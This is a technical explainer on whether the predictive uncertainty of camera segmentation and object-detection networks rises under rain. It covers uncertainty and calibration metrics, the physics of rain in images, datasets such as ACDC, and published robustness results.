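# Does Predictive Uncertainty Rise on Rainy Driving Images? Detecting Weather Shift in Perception and Risk Models

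## What it means for uncertainty to detect rain

Self-driving cars and many driver-assistance systems use neural networks to interpret camera images. One common task is semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian and gives each class a probability. Engineers can compute an uncertainty score from those probabilities or from the network's internal activations. The score should be higher when the prediction is less reliable. Such scores are appealing partly because they might warn when a car meets conditions that the training images did not cover, of which bad weather is the most common example.

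Suppose a segmentation network trained only on images of clear days receives a frame from heavy rain. A drop on the lens blurs half of a pedestrian, and the wet road reflects headlights where the training images showed dull asphalt. The network still labels every pixel, because its output layer has no class for "cannot tell". Asking whether its uncertainty rises on this frame involves several questions, and an uncertainty score can do well on one and badly on another.

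### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Weather shift is the change in input images when a network trained mostly in clear weather is used in rain, fog or snow. It is mostly a form of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for a given scene stays the same. For example, a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian in a downpour. Under semantic shift, images contain objects that belong to none of the training classes, so no available label is correct. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) gives lost cargo, wildlife and road debris as examples.

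Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) made the same distinction in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, where they tested traffic-object classifiers under several kinds of shift. They described varying weather as "mainly covariate shift" and used traffic cones and rubbish bins as the objects the classifier never learned.

Rain is mainly, but not entirely, a covariate shift. In the textbook definition of covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output does not. If the input is the image, heavy rain can change that relation too. When a drop completely covers a pedestrian, the scene's correct label stays the same, but the pixels no longer contain the information needed to find the pedestrian. Rain may also change which objects are on the road (fewer cyclists, more umbrellas), as well as how they look. One of the main disagreements about uncertainty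 scores, discussed below, depends on these exceptions.

The distinction also matters when reading research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding from a score whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Both a rainy image and a fallen crate can qualify. Shoeb and colleagues note that the term has no universally accepted definition, and their own survey uses it only for unknown categories of object. A method with excellent OOD results may therefore have been tested on objects such as crates but never on rain.

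### Three questions about one score

A standard uncertainty score is predictive entropy. If the network gives class *k* the probability $p_k$, then

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k .$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. With three classes, the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11 (using natural logarithms), while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. In segmentation, each pixel has its own entropy, and the average over pixels is a simple score for the whole image.

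The weakest test is whether the average uncertainty score rises on rainy images. It often does, at least when researchers simulate the damage to the images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that every OOD detector it examined responded to ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial corruptions.

A stronger demand is that the score separate rainy images from clear ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For a score *s* it has a direct reading as a probability:

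$$\text{shift AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{rain}}) > s(x_{\text{clear}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x_{\text{rain}}) = s(x_{\text{clear}})\big).$$

The shift AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen rainy image has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The shift AUROC does not measure whether the network's labels are correct.

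The remaining question does look. Replace "rainy" with "wrong" and "clear" with "correct" in the formula, and the result is the error AUROC, the chance that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. A companion property is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. If a network labels 100 objects with 70% confidence each, about 70 of the labels should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts *N* predictions into *B* bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

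$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\big| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin *b*, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence.

Error AUROC and ECE measure different things. Error AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every confidence value would leave it unchanged but could make the ECE much worse. Conversely, Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describes a model that always predicts the same class with the same confidence, equal to that class's share of the data. Its ECE is perfect, but its error AUROC is 0.5 because a constant score does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

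Diet and colleagues cut single objects out of BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from US cities, and trained networks to sort them into seven classes. They applied rain filters to the 4,867 test cutouts. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of their three networks, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 72.9% under the heavy-rain filter, while the ECE rose only from 0.011 to 0.032.

The overall gap between accuracy and average confidence cannot exceed the ECE, so average confidence must have been at least 93.7% on the original cutouts and at most 76.1% in heavy rain, a fall of more than 17 points. Uncertainty therefore rose roughly in line with the drop in accuracy. This is fairly encouraging, but the network had already seen rain in about 1,900 of its roughly 25,000 training cutouts, and neither figure measures how well the score ranks individual mistakes.

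The same accuracies show how easily a shift detector can be mistaken for an error detector. A score that separates the heavy-rain cutouts perfectly from the original ones, but is pure noise within each group, has a shift AUROC of 1. In a pool with equal numbers of rainy and original cutouts, its error AUROC is 0.70, which is above 0.5 only because mistakes are more common in rain. Among the rainy cutouts alone, where a driver or a planning system would want help, its error AUROC is 0.5. An error AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images were in the pool.

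### A real rise that makes a poor detector

An example with invented numbers shows how the average score and the shift AUROC measure different things. Suppose the scores on clear images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores on rainy images follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 1. With 1,000 images of each kind, the difference between the two averages would be about 22 times its standard error, far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

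The difference between a random rainy score and a random clear one then has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\text{shift AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.76,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three times in four, the rainy image has the higher score. Now put an alarm on the score and allow it to go off on 5% of clear images. That false-alarm rate fixes the threshold at 1.645. On the rainy curve, 1.645 lies 0.645 standard deviations above the mean, and only 26% of rainy images exceed it. The alarm misses the other 74%. An engineer who insisted on catching 95% of the rainy images would have to lower the threshold to −0.645, and would then flag 74% of the clear ones as well.

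The table shows how far apart the curves must be before the detector becomes useful.

| Gap between the means, in standard deviations | Shift AUROC | Rainy images flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% |

Even an AUROC of 0.92, which would look good in most results tables, leaves more than a third of the rainy images unflagged. Real scores are less tidy than this. Entropy, for instance, cannot fall below zero, and its distribution on clear images tends to have a long upper tail, which makes a low false-alarm rate even harder to reach. So a chart of rising average uncertainty is weak evidence that the score can detect rain. A later section covers how to choose a threshold for a car on the road.

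### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An uncertainty score can rise for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data, so more data would reduce it. In Corbière's example, a forecaster who is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50% is expressing aleatoric uncertainty, while one who gives 20% as a best estimate but admits that it rests on little data is also expressing epistemic uncertainty.

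A single set of probabilities cannot tell the two apart, because an even split between classes has the same entropy whatever caused it. The usual remedy is to obtain several predictions for the same image from *M* versions of the network, and to split the entropy of their average:

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + I .$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions and serves as the aleatoric part. The remaining term, *I*, is the mutual information between the prediction and the network's parameters. It measures how much the versions' predictions differ and serves as the epistemic part.

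Corbière works through three cases with three classes. If every version puts all its probability on the same class, both parts are zero. If every version answers one third, one third, one third, the total is 1.10 and all of it is aleatoric, since the versions agree that the image is ambiguous. If each version is certain but they divide evenly among the three classes, the total is again 1.10 and all of it is epistemic. (The thesis prints the mutual information of the last two cases the wrong way round, though its explanation in words is right.)

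Rain can raise both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, even within a single frame. Corbière uses raindrops and sun glare as his driving examples of aleatoric uncertainty and a snow-covered road as an example of epistemic uncertainty. If spray hides the lower half of a car, training on more rainy images won't recover the missing detail. Headlight reflections on wet asphalt are visible but unlike anything in a clear-weather training set, and a few thousand rainy images might teach the network to ignore them. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) shows a rainy street scene of this mixed kind, in which overcast light, reflections and raindrops together increase uncertainty about road edges and lane markings. This single example shows that the effect occurs, but not how often.

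The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the system's inputs. Corbière notes that an extra input feature can separate classes that previously overlapped, which lowers the aleatoric uncertainty but may raise the epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model needs more data. By the same reasoning, a car hidden by spray in a camera image may be easy to detect once the system adds radar.

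Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps an engineer decide whether to collect more rainy images, since more data reduces only the epistemic part. The distinction may not matter for an alarm. Corbière argues that if a driving system's total uncertainty is high enough, the car should warn the driver or hand back control, whatever the cause.

The epistemic part may become a worse rain detector as training data accumulates, even though it is supposed to grow with distance from that data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that more data narrows the range of plausible parameters, so the versions of the network agree more and *I* shrinks everywhere. In its experiment, a small Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, fitted on top of a fixed image network, got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the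 training set grew. By the same argument, adding millions of clear-weather frames could weaken the epistemic signal in rain, although the rain would be exactly as unfamiliar as before. This was a toy experiment, and how far the effect occurs in large driving networks would have to be tested.

### Should the score flag the rain or the mistake?

Researchers also disagree about what an ideal score would do on the rainy frame. Some hold that it should flag any unfamiliar input, because a network's test results apply to conditions like those of the test. A correct label in unfamiliar rain may be partly luck, so on this view the score should flag the frame even if the label is right. Some benchmarks adopt this view. *ImageNet-OOD* traces it to the 2020 method Generalized ODIN, whose evaluation counted every covariate-shifted image as out-of-distribution.

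*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts make the task ill-posed even though the list of classes has not changed. For those inputs, the goal should be to flag the image and discard the prediction, not to generalise. A pedestrian completely covered by a raindrop is one example.

Others hold that the score should rise only where the prediction gets worse, because a warning about a correct prediction is a false alarm. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue this most fully in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They observe that researchers usually present OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether the score predicts an "outlier" label that has nothing to do with the classifier. Under covariate shift that label is also subjective, because someone has to decide how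 much drizzle makes an image an outlier. Worse, this test rewards a score for staying low on ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong.

Diet and colleagues' network correctly labelled 73% of cutouts with simulated heavy rain. A perfect rain detector would flag every rainy cutout, which is the right result if the aim is to detect rain. If the aim is to predict the network's errors, 73% of those warnings would be false.

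*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a criterion from Averly and Chao that builds the second view into the definition of OOD by using the model's prediction results to decide whether an image is OOD. The same rainy image can then be in-distribution for a robust network and OOD for a fragile one. *TrustLoRA* (2025) describes the goal as a system that accepts only correct predictions on known classes and rejects both mistakes under covariate shift and objects of unknown classes. It also reports that models struggle to tell familiar objects under covariate shift from unfamiliar ones. This is a concern for the first view, because a score that rises sharply for every wet car will be of little use for spotting a fallen crate in the rain.

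Li and colleagues also argue that engineers choose architectures and training images so that a network's output stays the same when lighting, position or weather changes. A network that succeeds at this gives the same probabilities in rain as in sunshine, so a score computed from those probabilities cannot detect the rain. When they instead trained a network to be uncertain on a broad set of outlier images, its accuracy on covariate-shifted inputs fell by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. They used a small network and small pictures of animals and vehicles, so the size of the drop may not carry over to driving.

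The second view also has a measurement problem. Jaeger and colleagues point out that error AUROC can reward a bad classifier, because a method that alters the network so that it makes additional, easily spotted mistakes will raise its error AUROC. They prefer the error rate among the predictions that the system accepts, averaged over all thresholds, which penalises the extra mistakes directly. When they compared methods this way across image corruptions, unfamiliar sub-types of known classes and entirely new classes, the probability of the top class performed best overall, ahead of more elaborate scores.

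The two views mostly agree in a cloudburst, when the network can see almost nothing, so its input is unfamiliar and its labels are often wrong. They disagree about moderate rain, where the images look clearly different but most of the labels are still right. The second view seems stronger there. A car can already detect rain with the sensor that controls its wipers, so an uncertainty score is worth computing mainly to identify which of the network's labels are wrong, which the sensor cannot do.

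## What rain does to camera images and to models trained in clear weather

Rain hides detail in a camera image and adds patterns that are not in the scene. The more accuracy a model loses as a result, the more its uncertainty should rise.

### Water in the air and on the glass

Most falling drops are too small for a camera to show individually. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculated this for the camera behind KITTI, a German driving dataset. In rain falling at 50 mm an hour, only 1.24% of the drops cover a pixel or more. These few make the visible streaks, and the rest act together like thin fog. The standard model for the foggy part is

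$$I_{\text{att}}(x) = I(x)\,L(x) + A(x), \qquad L(x) = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d(x)} ,$$

where $I(x)$ is the clear image at pixel *x*, *R* is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and $d(x)$ is the distance to the object. The distance has to be in kilometres, because in metres the formula would make light rain hide a car five metres ahead. *L* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. *A* is daylight that the drops scatter into the lens, and it grows as *L* shrinks.

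When rain falls at 5 mm an hour, 91% of the light from an object 100 m away reaches the camera. This drops to 65% at 50 mm an hour and 34% at 200 mm. Rain also scatters daylight into the camera, which adds a grey haze, so distant objects lose contrast first. Since they are also small in the image, a distant pedestrian is among the first things to disappear.

Rain streaks do less harm than their prominence suggests. They add thin bright edges to an image but hide little of the scene. Each drop crosses a pixel in a fraction of the exposure time, so it leaves a half-transparent line. Streaks show up mainly against dark backgrounds because each drop gathers light from a field of view of about 165°, including the sky.

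Drops on the lens or windscreen are much closer to the camera than falling rain and cover far more of the image. An out-of-focus drop replaces the detail behind it with a smooth smear, which may cover empty sky or a child at a crossing. In the rainy frames of nuScenes, a large driving dataset, Tremblay and colleagues found out-of-focus drops on the lens and no visible falling rain, yet an object detector kept about half its accuracy on these frames. The warning in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, that a single drop can easily incapacitate a camera is therefore too strong as a general rule.

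Spray from other vehicles both fills the air and wets the glass. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) describes a static test in which a camera faced a vehicle surrounded by spray. The detector never found the vehicle with windscreen cleaning off, but with cleaning on, average precision, which reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right, reached 70.9% by day and 29.4% at night. Cleaning no longer helped at night when the vehicle's brake lights were on, apparently because the spray scattered their light. This is a single scene, but it shows that whether the wipers are running can matter more than the rainfall rate.

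### Wet ground and poor light

A wet road reflects lights and objects above it, and a network may label the reflection as a real object. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019), a survey on detecting pedestrians and cyclists, lists reflections among the causes of false detections, though it does not single out wet roads. It suggests tracking objects from frame to frame, because a reflection in one frame may be gone in the next.

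Measuring the effect of wet roads alone is difficult. In *A real time vehicles detection algorithm for vision based sensors* (2011), a system for cameras at crossroads had an error rate below 1% on clear days and 11% in its worst night sequence, which had very poor lighting and reflections from the pavement. Darkness and reflections changed together, so their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

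Segmentation results are a better clue. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) took five networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of central European street scenes in good weather, and tested them on images they had recorded in fog, night, rain and snow. They scored each class by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area the two cover, and averaged over classes to get the mIoU.

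All five networks labelled sidewalks worse in rain than in fog, but buildings better. DeepLabv3+, for example, scored 29.8% on sidewalks in rain and 57.6% in fog, while it scored 82.3% on buildings in rain and 61.5% in fog. This is consistent with the physics, since fog hides distant objects, whereas rain changes the nearby ground and makes asphalt and paving both dark and shiny. However, the rain and fog images come from different drives, so differences between the streets may explain part of the gap.

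Rain clouds also dim the light. Cameras compensate by exposing longer or amplifying the signal, which restores the average brightness but can add motion blur or noise. Real rain often falls at night, too. In Raincouver, a small rain dataset that Sakaridis and colleagues list for comparison, 95 of the 326 rainy images were taken at night.

Some of this damage also leaves people unable to tell what parts of an image show. Annotators for ACDC first labelled each image alone, then looked again with the surrounding video and a clear-weather picture of the same place. Across fog, night, rain and snow combined, about 85% of the pixels had a reliable label from the image alone. Another 7.5% needed the extra material, and roughly 7.5% stayed unlabelled. A network's confident prediction for a pixel that people can't label from the image alone is usually a guess, so the dataset includes a scoring rule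 for uncertainty, described in the next section.

### Simulated, rendered and recorded rain

The ideal way to measure the effect of rain is to compare two images of the same street that differ only in the weather. Applying a rain filter to a clear image comes closest, because the street, the objects and the correct labels stay the same, and researchers can increase the severity in fixed steps. Diet and colleagues used rain filters this way in their experiment. However, a filter may not reproduce everything that real rain does to an image, and the most widely used set of filters, Common Corruptions, has 15 types, none of which is rain.

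Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested many segmentation models on Cityscapes images with these filters applied at medium severity and on real bad-weather images from ACDC. Across models, the average score on the filtered images correlated with the score on ACDC at 0.759. Scores under the snow filter correlated strongly with scores in real snow (0.867), but the correlation for fog was weak (0.349). The frost filter, which overlays a picture of frost, had a higher correlation with real fog (0.680), so a filter's name doesn't reliably indicate which weather it imitates best.

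A correlation of this kind shows that models that do well on filtered images also tend to do well in real weather, which is useful for choosing a model. For uncertainty, the size of the accuracy loss is what matters, and the correlation does not show that the filter lowers accuracy as much as real weather does, because a uniformly better model would score higher on both sets anyway.

Physics-based rendering gives finer control because it lets researchers set the rainfall rate, which ordinary recordings do not include. Tremblay and colleagues estimated the distance of every pixel, applied the fog formula, simulated the paths of all drops larger than 1 mm and drew each drop as a streak. The rendered streets stayed dry, so they trained an image-translation network on clear and rainy nuScenes frames to add wetness. The network produced convincing wet streets but offered no control over the amount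 of rain, blurred the whole image, and in one case added the reflection of a pole that did not exist. When 67 people rated the images' realism from 0 to 1, real rain scored 0.77, translated images 0.68, physical rendering 0.44 and the two methods combined 0.52. Fully synthetic datasets such as SHIFT and MUAD generate the entire street by computer. Their results appear later, in the discussion of ensembles.

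The measurements of accuracy against rainfall rate date from 2020 and used networks that are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones. Six object detectors lost at least 12% of their accuracy at 200 mm an hour, and three of them lost 25–30%. Segmentation networks lost more, almost 60% in strong rain. ESPNet, one of the best three segmentation networks in clear weather, lost 85% at 200 mm an hour and came last. These figures describe cloudbursts. Most rain falls at a few millimetres an hour, where its fog-like effect on images is slight.

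Adding wetness to the images reduced detection accuracy much more than streaks and fog alone. With only streaks and fog, the detector YOLOv2 fell from 34.6% mean average precision (mAP) to 20.4% at 200 mm of rain an hour. On images that the translation network had also made wet, it fell to 7.5% at only 100 mm an hour. Some of that drop may come from blur introduced by the translation.

Training a detector on rendered rain is another way to check how realistic the rain is. YOLOv2 scored 32.5% on clear nuScenes frames and 16.3% on real rainy ones. (The paper's first table gives 24.7% and 11.1%, also roughly a halving.) Further training on the combined rendered and translated images raised its score in real rain to 19.7%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Either the rendered images lack much of what makes real rain hard for the detector, or 1,000 training images were too few.

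Real recordings don't raise doubts about realism, but they vary in more than weather. The ACDC dataset controls this other variation the most. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route in Switzerland in bad weather and again in clear weather, and used GPS to match the frames. They labelled 1,000 images each for fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 for night. With the matched clear frames, the dataset has about 8,000 images, which is the total *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) gives. Each bad-weather drive had only one adverse condition, so the rain images were taken in daytime.

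Sakaridis and colleagues argue that recording ACDC in Switzerland removes geography as a cause of any difference from Cityscapes, which also comes from central Europe. That is mostly fair, although ACDC includes highways and country roads. The camera sat behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it in clear weather, so a score that separates ACDC's rainy images from its clear ones may partly be detecting the windscreen. The team also kept only the stretches where the bad weather was intense, so results on ACDC don't show how a model handles drizzle.

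The other common datasets mix in more:

- BDD100K has only 213 rainy images among its 10,000 segmentation images, by Sakaridis and colleagues' count, and they found severe labelling errors in its bad-weather images.
- nuScenes has many rainy frames. Its weather tags record only whether it rained, and the rainy frames are also darker and come from different streets than the clear ones.
- DAWN is a small collection of traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. It has no matched clear images, so it suits a final test of an alarm better than a measurement of what rain costs.
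- CADC consists of Canadian winter drives and is mainly useful for snow.

These datasets include rain, so a model trained on the whole of one is not a clear-weather model. Tremblay and colleagues checked nuScenes' tags against historical weather records, and 6,028 of the 30,162 front-camera frames they kept were rainy, about one in five. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained on all 30,162 frames to become uncertain in rain. An experiment that finds no rise in uncertainty is hard to interpret unless the researchers removed the rainy frames from the training set.

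### Detectors trained only on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, with four classes (car, bus, truck and person). They then tested the detectors without adaptation on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images. Three of the detectors are from the fast YOLO family. The other two are Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which is built on a transformer. They measured performance with mAP50, which averages precision over the four classes and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least 50%.

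| Detector | mAP50 on clear BDD100K images | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2% | 0.0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0% | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 28.0% | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

Rain lowered each detector's score by between 19% and 35% relative to its score in clear weather. For four of the five detectors, only night caused a larger loss; for YOLO11m, snow was also slightly worse than rain. DETR scored very low even in clear weather and was probably undertrained, so its larger losses are weak evidence about transformers in general.

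In rain, the detectors lost 6–15% of their accuracy on cars, 21–27% on people and 51–68% on buses. The four classes count equally in the average score, so buses have a quarter of the weight although they are only 2% of the labelled objects in the rain images. About half of YOLO11m's total loss in rain comes from buses. Without them, its loss is 16% instead of 24%.

Rain may not have caused all of this. The clear baseline comes from BDD100K rather than ACDC's own clear images, so the country, camera and traffic change along with the weather. YOLO11m did slightly better in fog than in clear weather, and Mahin and colleagues set such gains to zero. Fog is unlikely to help a detector, so the ACDC scenes were probably easier in some other way. The study also lists 1,661 rain images, while the original ACDC has 1,000, and does not explain the difference.

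Differences in traffic density between the clear and rainy test images can distort comparisons of precision. Faster R-CNN's precision on cars fell from 48% on clear images to 26% in rain, but the clear images contain about 11 labelled cars each and the rainy ones about 4. The published precision and recall imply about 9.6 false car boxes per clear image and 9.7 per rainy one, assuming both metrics use the same threshold. Precision therefore fell because there were fewer real cars to find. Testing the same detectors on ACDC's matched clear frames would largely separate the effect of rain from other differences between the test sets.

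The YOLO models stayed well calibrated in rain. Their expected calibration error was about 0.02 in clear weather and slightly lower in rain, even though their accuracy dropped by a quarter. The error rose from 0.20 to 0.28 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.55 for DETR. However, this measure covers only the boxes that a detector outputs, so it doesn't account for missed objects. Faster R-CNN found 58% of the buses in clear weather and 40% in rain.

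Rain ranked differently in segmentation than in the detection study. In the 2021 ACDC tests, all five Cityscapes-trained networks did better in rain than in fog, snow or night, and they did worst at night. One likely reason for the different ranking is that segmentation also scores buildings, fences and other background that fog hides, while the detection study scored only vehicles and people. The training data differed too. How much rain hurts performance therefore depends on the task and the training set.

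### How much uncertainty ought to rise

A calibrated network's average confidence should fall by as much as its accuracy does. By that standard, the YOLO detectors' confidence should have fallen only a little in fog, however strange the images looked. It should have fallen considerably more in rain, but mostly for buses and people. An uncertainty score that rose evenly across the rainy image would give too many warnings about cars and too few about buses.

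The accuracy figures also suggest that most of the rise in uncertainty should be epistemic, the kind that more training data can reduce. HRNet, a segmentation network, scored 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes when trained on that dataset, but 44.8% on ACDC's rain images. Training on 400 rainy ACDC images instead raised the rain score to 72.7%, and training on all four ACDC conditions raised it to 77.7%, so more data recovered most of the loss. Some of the gain may have come from learning ACDC's camera and roads, which would make the share due to rain smaller.

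These are mIoU figures, but average confidence should follow pixel accuracy, which usually falls less because large, easy classes such as sky dominate the pixels. Still, HRNet lost more than a third of its mIoU between Cityscapes and real rain, so a confidence map that barely changed would be a serious failure. Barely changed confidence would be about right for a YOLO detector in fog.

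## Uncertainty from a single prediction in segmentation and object detection

The simplest uncertainty scores come from a single pass of the image through the network. They use probabilities that the network already computes, so a car can score every frame with almost no extra computation.

### From one pixel to one image

For each pixel, a segmentation network produces one number per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns a pixel's logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

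$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}} .$$

Suppose a pixel of dry asphalt has logits of 4 for road, 1 for sidewalk and 0 for car. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network labels the pixel as road. Its confidence, the highest probability, is 0.94, and its entropy is 0.27. If the asphalt gets wet and the road logit drops to 2, the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The label is still road, but confidence falls to 0.67 and entropy rises to 0.83. Only the gaps between the logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

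Unlike confidence, which is the probability of the top class, entropy depends on the probabilities of all classes. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have the same confidence as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. The choice of measure seems to make little difference in segmentation. In a large comparison of networks, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) got similar results with both.

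Averaging over all pixels to get one score for the image can hide a large local rise. Suppose a drop on the windscreen raises entropy from 0.1 to 0.8 in 5% of the pixels and entropy stays at 0.1 everywhere else. The image average becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.135 .$$

In a Cityscapes image of about two million pixels, the drop would cover about 100,000. Entropy there is eight times as high as before, but the average over the image rises by only 0.035.

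Whether an alarm can detect a change of 0.035 depends on how much average entropy varies among clear images. Networks are usually least certain along the edges between classes, so a crowded street has a higher average entropy than an empty highway. If the averages of clear images had a standard deviation of 0.035, the drop would move the score by one standard deviation, and an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about a quarter of such frames, as in the earlier example with two normal curves.

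Scoring smaller regions makes the drop easier to detect. If an engineer divides the image into 20 equal tiles and the drop fills one, that tile's average rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The highest tile average could then serve as the image's score, but a clear image with one confusing corner, such as a hedge behind a fence, would also score high. A map of uncertainty also shows where the rise is, which matters more to a planning system than how large the rise is.

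### Rendered rain and real bad weather

Two sets of experiments on segmentation networks give quite different answers to whether confidence falls enough. In the milder one, *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2025) trained networks on Cityscapes and tested them without further training on Rainy Cityscapes, which adds simulated rain and fog to the same kind of street scene. The tests used three settings with increasing rain and fog. One group of networks learned only from labelled images, and the other used UniMatchV2, a semi-supervised method that also learns from unlabelled images.

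Accuracy fell as the rain got heavier, while calibration stayed fairly stable. The table gives the results for the larger of the two network sizes, trained with labels for one eighth of the Cityscapes training images.

| | Labels only, clear | Labels only, strongest rain | UniMatchV2, clear | UniMatchV2, strongest rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 82.9% | 65.1% | 84.0% | 70.1% |
| ECE | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
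| Wrong pixels with above-median entropy | 83.5% | 86.7% | 58.6% | 63.1% |

Going by the ECE, both networks' average confidence in the strongest rain was within three percentage points of their pixel accuracy. If accuracy fell, confidence fell almost as much. Diet and colleagues' object classifiers behaved similarly under rain filters.

The last row of the table measures whether errors have high entropy. Landgraf and colleagues called a pixel uncertain if its entropy was above the median for its own image, so half of the pixels in every image are uncertain, whatever the weather. If rain raised entropy tenfold at every pixel, the same pixels would still count as uncertain. The percentages therefore measure only whether wrong pixels rank high within an image, not whether uncertainty rose in rain. A random score would get 50%. The network trained only on labelled images did much better on this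 test than UniMatchV2.

UniMatchV2's training may explain its poor result. The network learns to give a heavily altered image the same label it predicted for a lightly altered copy. This makes predictions steadier when an image changes, which helps accuracy in rain, but may also keep confidence high where the prediction is wrong.

Both networks' errors ranked higher in rain than in clear weather, but Landgraf and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the uncertainty improved is doubtful. Because exactly half of the pixels count as certain, the published figures imply the total share of wrong pixels. For the network trained only on labels, 94.2% of the certain pixels were correct in clear weather, so certain but wrong pixels made up 2.9% of the image. These were 16.5% of all errors, so about 17.6% of all pixels were wrong. The same calculation gives 21.7% in the strongest fog, as one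 would expect, but only 12.4% in the strongest rain.

A network whose mIoU dropped by 18 points probably did not make a third fewer mistakes. The clear and rainy test sets probably differ in their scenes or their number of unlabelled pixels, and the calculation may count unlabelled pixels as errors. The apparent improvement is therefore weak evidence that errors become easier to spot in rain. The comparison between the two training methods is more reliable because both were tested on the same images.

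The comparison by de Jorge and colleagues used real images and was much less reassuring. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, from older convolutional ones to the transformers of the time, and tested them on held-out Cityscapes images, on Indian streets from the IDD dataset, and on ACDC. The newer networks were clearly more robust. From Cityscapes to ACDC, mIoU error (100% minus the mIoU) roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the older ones, but calibration error rose about 40-fold for both.

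The 40-fold increase is less serious than it sounds, because the calibration error on Cityscapes was small to begin with. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but methods that lowered confidence on the ACDC images also reduced ECE, so it is fairly clear that the networks were overconfident there.

The ACDC figures pool fog, rain, snow and night, and ACDC's night images are the hardest for networks trained on Cityscapes, so the rise on rain images alone was probably smaller. But rendered rain is also probably too easy. Rainy Cityscapes has settings for the strength of rain and fog and the size of the drops, but none that makes the road wet, and wet ground caused much of the damage in the detection experiments described earlier. Landgraf and colleagues' networks were also newer and started from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a very large image collection.

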